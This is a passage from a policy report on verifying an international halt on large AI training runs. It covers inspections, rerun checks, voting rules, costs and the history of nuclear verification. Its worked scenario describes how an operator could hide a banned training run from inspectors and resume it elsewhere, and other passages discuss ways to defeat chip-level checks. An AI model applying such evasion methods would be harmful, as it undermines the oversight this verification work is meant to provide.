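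Most inspectors would not need to be AI researchers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that an inspector can check physical quantities while knowing less than the inspected party, but must know at least as much to judge an AI system's abilities. Verifying a halt defined by FLOP mostly requires people who can count chips and check seals, whereas inspecting a whole lab requires people who can read a frontier company's code and see what it is for. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), there are not yet standards or institutions for establishing whether AI evaluators are competent.

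### Managed access

Managed access is a procedure that lets chemical weapons inspectors enter sensitive places while the host hides what is irrelevant to the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a host facing a challenge inspection may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical tests to whether banned substances are present. It may also make inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

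In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden does not breach the treaty. It might lift part of a cover, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The host may not use these protections to conceal a breach.

Some of this would transfer easily to a data centre. Staff could cover screens and whiteboards, and inspectors could choose racks at random. By the rule of thumb for counting chips, checking 60 racks would be enough to detect tampering with 5 per cent of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends starting with trial visits of this kind, which would check only for interference with the remote monitoring. It notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came 13 years after the agency's founding.

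Logging off the computers during an inspection would not work in a data centre. In a chemical plant the evidence is mostly in the tanks and pipes, so the host can log off its computers without hiding much about weapons. In a data centre the evidence is on the computers, so the protection would have to apply to the information they contain. The sealed rerun site described earlier is meant to provide that protection. Its report of whether a result matches is similar to a chemical test that shows only whether a banned substance is present. A host that refused to uncover a rack could switch it off and let inspectors watch its power meter instead.

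### Who runs the inspections

In the MIRI treaty, a technical body would collect declarations and coordinate inspections under the American and Chinese governing council described earlier. Both countries would also run their own verification, and the technical body would have to give them everything it learned, unfiltered. This might reassure the United States and China, but it would be much less attractive to France or Japan, because the American and Chinese governments would receive French and Japanese companies' secrets.

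The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues for involving countries without frontier AI companies, because they have no such company to favour and no use for a rival's methods. It suggests Australia, which rescued the test ban treaty in 1996 by taking the blocked text to the UN General Assembly, and which hosts 21 of the ban's monitoring facilities. It concedes that China would not regard an American ally as neutral. A mixed team might solve the problem, with the United States and China each vetting members from countries friendly to the other.

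Voting rules matter even more than ownership. The rules in the MIRI treaty differ from those for chemical challenge inspections:

| | Chemical challenge inspection | MIRI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a request | Three quarters of the council, within 12 hours | Either the United States or China |
| Time to get inside | Up to 108 hours after reaching the country | 24 hours after the council's decision |
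| Searches at the exit | Goods vehicles, but not people or their cars | People and vehicles |
| Longest visit | 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more | No limit |
| Visits per country per year | No limit | 20 |
| Inspectors | Nobody from the accusing or accused state | People whom both states approve |

The MIRI treaty is better on speed and exit searches, and both matter more for a model that fits on a few drives than for a chemical plant. In 108 hours, 100,000 H100s could do about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. But the council decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Even the test ban, which requires 30 of 51 votes in favour, doesn't let the accused state block a visit alone. A veto would look suspicious, and inspectors already stationed at declared sites would not need a vote, but inspecting a suspected undeclared site would require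 the suspected state's consent. The chemical treaty's rule, under which a visit goes ahead unless a large majority objects, would fix this, but only if the council had more than two members.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would go further and have unusual computing patterns trigger inspections automatically, so that no government had to accuse another. The difficulty is false alarms. In the power-meter simulation described earlier, a full day's readings gave a false alarm at about one innocent site in a thousand. At that rate, checking 200 sites daily would produce about 73 false alarms a year. If half of those alarms were in one country, they would use up its 20 inspections in less than seven months.

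An alarm could instead start a small check automatically. Suppose each alarm led to ten reruns of work the site had logged for the hours in question, and one honest log entry in 10,000 failed its rerun because of a hardware fault. The reruns would then fail to clear a false alarm about once in 14 years. If a hidden run had used half the site and the operator had covered it with false entries, ten reruns would have a 99.9 per cent chance of exposing it, unless the false entries could pass. Governments would need to meet only about the few alarms that the reruns did not clear.

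### From alarm to ruling

An alarm may come from a broken sensor, an unusual but legal job, or a violation by a customer, an employee, or the government itself. A second meter can usually rule out a broken sensor. Rerunning the logged work can distinguish a legal job from a false log. Mismatches between the rerun and the log on only one server suggest a hardware fault, while mismatches across thousands of chips suggest forgery.

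Working out who is responsible for a real breach is harder. The MIRI treaty requires a government that discovers a banned run on its territory to stop the run and report it, so its behaviour over the next few days would be evidence of whether it was responsible. According to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, the OPCW has responded to members that fell short of their obligations with measures ranging from informal clarification to technical help. If an AI inspectorate treated every fault as cheating, hosts would soon start hiding their faults.

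Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly severe responses to unclear evidence:

1. The verifier asks for an explanation.
2. It investigates the suspicious chips, buildings or staff more intensively, for example by rerunning more of their work. This also costs the operator time, which gives it a reason to keep tidy records.
3. It asks for more disclosure. A test that normally reports only yes or no could report more, though a few kilobytes might be enough to leak an algorithm. More of the operator's own staff could then examine the records and, as a last resort, the verifier could read the code itself.
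4. In an extreme case, it demands that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.
5. Other governments impose part of a penalty without proof, so that a cheat can't get away with a long series of ambiguous violations.

The MIRI treaty sets deadlines for the start of this process. An accused state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the chemical treaty. If the council finds a breach, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend that other members take "protective actions" to stop the dangerous work. The council has no deadline for reaching a decision, and the consensus rule allows the accused power to block any decision.

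Enforcement can stall under other treaties too. The OPCW's members can impose sanctions and refer a grave case to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. The IAEA's board can declare a breach but can't compel a government to do anything. A halt agreement could rely less on votes by settling some consequences in advance. For example, a site that had not explained an alarm within five days would have to switch off the chips concerned unless both powers agreed otherwise. The accused state could still disobey, but other governments could respond without first debating whether the evidence was good enough.

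### Daley's feedback loop

Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks that attempts to resolve doubts in this way could make agreement harder. He argues from the history of arms control that fear of spying, uncertainty about compliance and demands for access reinforce one another. For example, a state might give its rival minute-by-minute power readings, realise that they reveal when its companies run experiments, and offer daily totals instead. The rival can then no longer see the pattern of power use during a training run, and opponents of the treaty within that country say that compliance is impossible to verify. To satisfy them, the rival demands inspectors in the control room, which alarms the first state even more.

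Daley concludes that better monitoring technology can leave less room for agreement. Software that is better at finding a hidden training run in power data is also better at working out a rival's research schedule from the same data. States must also consider what future software could extract from records they hand over now.

His main remedy is what he calls filterability. Before a monitoring method was used, a technical body would have to establish what it reveals beyond compliance, including when someone combines many readings. The regime would limit how long anyone could keep the data, and the inspected state could audit what inspectors had collected and disclosed. Researchers have reduced such leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that filtering would work for a whole regime against a hostile government. Filtering suits instruments better than people, since nobody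 can audit what an inspector remembers, so whole-lab inspections would be the hardest to filter.

Daley also proposes that anyone who opposes an agreement because a state could evade the checks should have to submit that claim to a panel both sides trust. The panel would use agreed assumptions, have other researchers repeat the tests and publish the range of uncertainty. Daley wants joint tests to start before negotiating positions harden. An international group of seismologists spent two decades on such work before the test ban, and he thinks AI needs much shorter cycles. He also wants a fast challenge process and penalties that increase in steps, from closer inspection to the loss of access to the other side's market.

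Daley expects these measures to slow the loop but not end it. Arms control has one other limit on demands because they apply to both sides, as the United States found when it considered Soviet inspections of its own missile factories. This restrains a government that wants a treaty, but not the treaty's opponents at home, who may be pleased if the other side refuses.

### A test case

Suppose a halt bans runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a declared site with 50,000 H100s may do only inference. On 1 March the operator secretly starts training on half of the chips. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, the run will take 116 days and end on 25 June. A power meter detects the pattern of power use typical of training after a full day. The table uses the MIRI treaty's deadlines until the inspectors arrive and the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadlines after that. It assumes that the council decides in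 one day, nobody vetoes the visit, and the run continues throughout.

| Date | Step | FLOP done so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Alarm. Inspectors check the meter's seals and a second meter, then ask for an explanation | 9 × 10^23 |
| 7 March | The explanation is due. The operator says it was testing an approved model on a huge batch of questions | 5 × 10^24 |
| 8 March | Ten logged jobs go to the rerun site, and several fail | 6 × 10^24 |
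| 9 March | The council approves a challenge inspection | 7 × 10^24 |
| 10 March | Inspectors enter | 8 × 10^24 |
| 13 March | The 84 hours run out | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 16 March | Preliminary report | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 12 April | Final report | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 25 June | The run would end | 10^26 |

The procedure is fast enough for this limit, because inspectors enter when the run is 8 per cent complete and the final report comes more than two months before the run would end. With a limit of 10^25, the run would finish on 12 March, while the inspectors were still in the building. With the MIRI treaty's limit of 10^24, it would finish about four hours after the alarm.

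The operator would probably use the delay to hide the run. It knows from 2 March that the verifier is suspicious, and has eight days to stop the run, copy the half-trained weights onto drives and clear the chips. Inspectors might then find a data centre doing only inference. They could still prove that the log was false, because the operator had already committed to its entries and the power readings would contradict any claim that the chips had been idle. But the operator could resume training from the saved weights at another site, so it would lose little of the computing it had already done.

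Doing the technical checks first would help a great deal. The inspectors could order the reruns on 2 March, without waiting five days for an explanation, and have a result the next day. If several failed, resident inspectors could seal the storage, search people at the exits and have the chips switched off at once, when the run was about 2 per cent complete. The council could debate afterwards whether a company or a government was to blame.

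An innocent operator would also gain from this order. If the batch of questions was real, the reruns would match and the inspectors could close the case within a day or so, before it became a diplomatic incident. A mistaken shutdown would be fairly cheap. At the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for renting an H100, 25,000 idle chips would cost $1.2 million a day, which a common fund could repay. Customers who lost service would put the damage higher, and an operator shut down by mistake several times a year would have good reason to complain.

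## In what order a checkable halt could be set up

The inspectors in that test case had a power meter they could trust, a log of every job and a working rerun site. No large data centre has all three today. Governments could halt training first and set these up while the chips are idle, or set them up first and halt training once they work.

### Stopping first

An idle data centre is cold and draws almost no power, so it is much easier to check than a busy one. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues relies on this by requiring operators to switch off any chips whose use its technical body can't establish. The shutdown must then be confirmed, by inspectors or other approved methods, for as long as the chips are meant to stay off. No method of checking busy chips has yet withstood a serious attempt to defeat it, so the treaty, read strictly, would close nearly every large AI site on the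 first day. The technical body could then let sites reopen as engineers showed that the instruments worked. A site might restart inference once inspectors had counted its chips and limited the traffic between them, and restart small training runs once taps and reruns worked there.

The order of reopening would be hard to negotiate. About 72 per cent of the computing sold since 2022 went to sites in the United States and about 10 per cent to China, so a full shutdown would idle roughly seven American chips for every Chinese one. Reopening equal numbers of chips in each country would erase the American advantage for a while, whereas reopening equal percentages would require China to agree to stay behind.

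*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a milder first step, unplugging the cables between racks, which would make training much slower but not impossible. Each rack could still serve any model that fits on it, and inspectors could visually check that the cables were unplugged.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused their nuclear tests in November 1958, before they had agreed on any way to check one another. The pause lasted almost three years. France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed openly in September 1961 with dozens of tests that it had prepared while the talks continued. This preparation gave it an advantage when the pause collapsed, although a lack of monitoring instruments did not cause the collapse. During a training halt, a government could likewise prepare data, code and a building so that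 it could resume training when it left the halt.

### What idle chips would cost

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of this cost. Baker and colleagues assumed that renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, or $48 a day. At that rate, if the world has about 50 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026, switching them all off would cost roughly $2.4 billion a day, or nearly $900 billion a year. The American share would be about $1.7 billion a day and the Chinese share about $240 million.

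Rental prices include electricity and profit. Depreciation alone is about $16 a day for a $30,000 chip with a five-year life, or $800 million a day for the whole stock. Both totals are guesses. The stock is an extrapolation, newer chips cost less than an H100 for the same computing, and neither total includes the losses of businesses that depend on AI services.

Even the lower figure is a strong reason to pay for instruments early. The most optimistic expert estimate collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board for the price of building checks into chips was tens of millions of dollars. Even if the true price were ten times higher, it would be less than the cost of one day of worldwide idleness.

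### Building the instruments first

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter took this approach when it asked for tools and left the decision to use them for later. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, as part of creating "option value" for cooperation. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that investing in verification now affects which agreements will be politically possible later. The engineers who would build the tools mostly agree. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an account of a two-day workshop in Berkeley, says people in the field had not been meeting to agree on the next steps and who would take them.

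Scher and Thiergart say the work that takes longest must start early, including work on secure processors for existing chips, computing sites that both sides trust, chips that can only do inference, and better protection of model weights against theft.

The drawback is that training continues in the meantime. If the largest runs keep doubling in size every six months, they will be 16 times larger after two years of engineering. Scher and colleagues add that by then chips will have spread further, governments may have built secret sites, and a model dangerous enough to need limits on inference may already exist. A known starting date would also encourage a rush to train before it. France and China completed a series of nuclear tests in 1996, shortly before the test ban opened for signature.

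Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty to begin with a halt, but they also sketch a slower route to it, without dates, as a hypothetical and not a recommendation. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration and research on verification. The two countries would then exchange confidential lists of their most consequential AI systems and data centres each year, and warn each other before very large training runs. Next they would negotiate limits while testing ways of checking chip use, and only then bring the treaty into force.

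### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the plan. When the pause on new training ends, work resumes under "Total Research Transparency". According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, companies would have to publish their algorithms and give access to their models, but would keep the weights private.

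Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to it, the two governments would first send inspectors to the chip factories, then trace existing chips through sales records, and finally move those chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", which the other side could audit. The planners expect to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

The missing 1.5 per cent of 50 million chips would be 750,000 H100 equivalents. Working together at 40 per cent of peak speed, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four days. Plan A accepts this because, by its calculation, a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan can therefore tolerate a breach that would defeat a strict limit on FLOP, but its safety depends on a forecast of how quickly a small project could improve its AI, which is much harder to check than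 a chip count.

The monitoring equipment for whitesites is one to two years away. The scenario places the deal in the late 2020s, so engineers who started now could finish in time. In practice, Plan A proposes building the equipment before the pause. If a crisis brought the pause forward to next spring, inspectors would have to work without it. Plan A concedes that slow progress on verification would make the plan riskier, more frantic and more expensive, but still favours it over the alternatives.

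### A timetable

| Stage | Measure | Published time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First days | Locate the largest data centres | Days or weeks | Guess, Scher and colleagues |
| First days | Count chips at declared sites and install cameras | At once, if states give access | Guess, Scher and Thiergart |
| First days | Declare sites with over 100,000 H100 equivalents | 10 days | Suggested deadline, Scher and colleagues |
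| Months | Declare sites with over 10,000 | 40 days | Suggested deadline, Scher and colleagues |
| Months | Register every group of more than 16 and move it to a monitored site | 120 days | Draft treaty deadline, Scher and colleagues |
| Months | Build a demonstration network tap | A few months | Guess, Cankaya and colleagues |
| Months | Install taps and rerun sites widely | Weeks or months | Design goal, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* |
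| A year or more | Attack a 16-chip pilot and publish the results | 18 months | Project schedule, Lucid Computing |
| A year or more | Equip Plan A's whitesites | 1–2 years | Guess, Astral Codex Ten |
| A year or more | Add secure processors to existing chips | 1–3 years | Guess, Scher and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart |
| A year or more | Build strong protection into new chips | 2–5 years, then production | Guess, Scher and colleagues |

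Every development time in the table is a guess or a goal, because nobody has finished one of these systems at full scale. The last estimate comes from a 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and still expected two to five years. According to the 2024 report, less secure versions might be ready within months.

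The suggested deadlines also have a gap. A site with 90,000 H100s would have 40 days to declare itself and could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 32 days. Lowering the cut-off for the ten-day deadline from 100,000 chips to 10,000 would close the gap for a limit of 10^26, but not for the MIRI treaty's own limit of 10^24, which 10,000 chips can reach in three days. To enforce that lower limit, governments would have to switch off known sites on the first day.

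Time is a bigger obstacle than money for some of the equipment. Cankaya estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the site, or under $300,000 for a $3 billion site. Taps on the much faster links inside the building would probably have to be installed in phases.

### How the nuclear powers built their tools

The United States began Project Vela in 1959, during the pause in testing, to find out how well it could detect other countries' nuclear explosions. The first pair of Vela satellites went into orbit in October 1963, a week after the ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water took effect. Within four years, the project had shown that a country could watch for tests in space without anyone's permission. Later Vela satellites could also detect tests in the atmosphere.

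Learning to detect underground tests took longer. During the 1960s, Vela paid for about 120 seismic stations around the world with identical instruments, so seismologists could easily compare their recordings. In 1964 the project exploded a nuclear device of about five kilotons in a salt dome in Mississippi, and in 1966 it exploded a much smaller one in the cavity left by the first. The cavity muffled the second blast by the factor of 70 mentioned earlier. Seven years of work had therefore improved detection, but had also shown that one way of cheating was possible.

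The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts in 1976, on a Swedish proposal, to work on a system that all countries could share. The group included seismologists from both sides of the Cold War and had no authority to negotiate a treaty. In a two-month trial in 1984, stations in more than 30 countries exchanged brief readings, such as the arrival times of waves, over the telegraph links that weather services used. In a second trial in 1991, they exchanged the recordings themselves. Four data centres analysed the recordings in parallel, which proved cumbersome, so the experts redesigned the system around a single centre. The third trial, the first at full scale, began in January 1995, nearly 19 years after the group was set up and a year after treaty negotiations had started. Its network became the basis of the one that the CTBTO runs today.

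The Joint Verification Experiment was much quicker. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the idea in late 1987, and in August and September 1988 each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The Americans placed a cable in a hole near the Soviet device and calculated the size of the blast from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. Washington had accused Moscow of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit set by a 1974 treaty, partly because a test in Kazakhstan shakes distant seismometers harder than one of the same size in Nevada. American seismologists could now use a directly measured Soviet explosion to correct their formula for estimating blast size. The experiment also showed that rivals could bring instruments to each other's secret sites. New inspection rules followed in June 1990, and the 1974 treaty took effect that December, three years after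 the two countries had agreed to the experiment.

These programmes do not show that a ban must wait for finished instruments. The 1963 ban came before the satellites. For the 1996 treaty, the science came first, but the CTBTO installed most of its stations after the established nuclear powers had stopped testing.

Privately run pilots are AI verification's equivalent of Project Vela, but the American and Chinese governments have announced nothing like the 1988 experiment. Each could let the other's engineers attach meters and taps to one of its data centres, run a training job of known size, and see whether both teams measured the same total. Such trials should be faster than the nuclear ones, because engineers can repeat a training run every week and don't need a nuclear explosion. But the trials would have to continue for as long as the halt did, because training methods change, unlike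 the rock under a test site, and a monitor that detects today's methods may fail on those of 2028.

### Would inspections be enough now?

In AI Frontiers, Choussat and Khoja defend their plan for whole-lab inspection against people who think a slowdown must wait for better technology. They say these opponents argue that governments would reject instruments that leaked secrets, and that instruments that protect secrets are not yet robust. For example, a determined state could extract a chip's secret key or use a laser to alter its memory. Choussat and Khoja reply that inspectors who can read everything do not need such instruments. Scher and Thiergart take a middle position, saying that most technical methods need years of research but that physical access can often replace them.

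*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is more doubtful about quick checks on inference. Its author would be confident that they slowed training substantially only if at least one of three conditions held:

- proofs of work or memory accounted for more than 95 per cent of the computing
- the verifier wiped the chips' memory every few minutes
- reruns reduced the room for hidden messages in the outputs to below 0.01 per cent

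No prototype had met any of them, and the essay calls the feasibility of quick checks "still an open question". Amodo estimates that a single memory wipe takes about 43 minutes, which shows how far the second is from being met.

Part of this dispute is political, because Choussat and Khoja assume a degree of access that many governments would refuse. The factual question is how much computing a government could hide at a site that inspectors know about and can enter freely. At a site with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 8 per cent of the chips' time for a year, and a run of 10^24 would take about 0.08 per cent. Choussat and Khoja expect people who read the logs and question the staff to notice hidden computing, while their opponents expect a state that controls the logs, the chips and the staff to hide it successfully. Inspectors seem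 much more likely to notice the larger share than the smaller one, so inspections may be enough to verify a high limit but not a low one.

Nobody has measured how likely inspectors are to detect a hidden training run, but an exercise could. A team would hide runs in a working data centre, and inspectors would try to find them without knowing when they took place. In the earlier bet on cheating, deterrence required a chance of detection above 50 per cent in one case and above 90 per cent in the other, where the state had far more to gain. Finding five hidden runs out of five would show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance was above 50 per cent. Showing that it was above 90 per cent with the same confidence would take 29 out of 29. The results would apply only to cheats as skilled as the team, so each government would want its own specialists to hide the runs. The closest test so far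 is Lucid Computing's pilot, which tests instruments on 16 chips rather than inspectors in a large building.

### Who has to join at the start

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A halt could therefore begin with these two countries, but others would soon need to join.

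The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with rules in the United States alone and extend them abroad later, although its own scenario puts the international deal first. The group expects domestic limits to slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Domestic rules would also give inspectors practice at sites where the law already lets them in.

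The next members to recruit are the places that supply the chip industry, chiefly Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Astral Codex Ten describes the countries in this industry outside the United States and China as client states on "very short leashes", but their governments would be giving up large export earnings and might want a vote in return. Beijing would object to Taiwan signing as a state. The agreement could instead follow the IAEA, which inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants without treating Taiwan as a member state. Scher and colleagues propose halting production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor, so a government that stayed out would put its own chip industry at risk.

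Countries that host data centres matter because inspectors would need their governments' permission to enter, even where American companies own the computers. About 18 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 is outside the United States and China, and American companies own much of it. That share would be some 9 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026. Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies rent chips, would have to give permission early.

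Plan A would later put new Chinese data centres in Canada and new American ones in Mongolia, where the rival power could easily seize them. If the deal collapsed, each owner would destroy its own chips to keep the other from taking them. That prospect could discourage both countries from leaving, but the sites would take years to build, so they could not protect a halt in its first months.

The test ban still needs nine ratifications to take effect. A halt could avoid this delay by taking effect as soon as the United States and China ratified it. It could also set a date by which the chipmaking and hosting countries had to admit inspectors or lose their supply of new chips.
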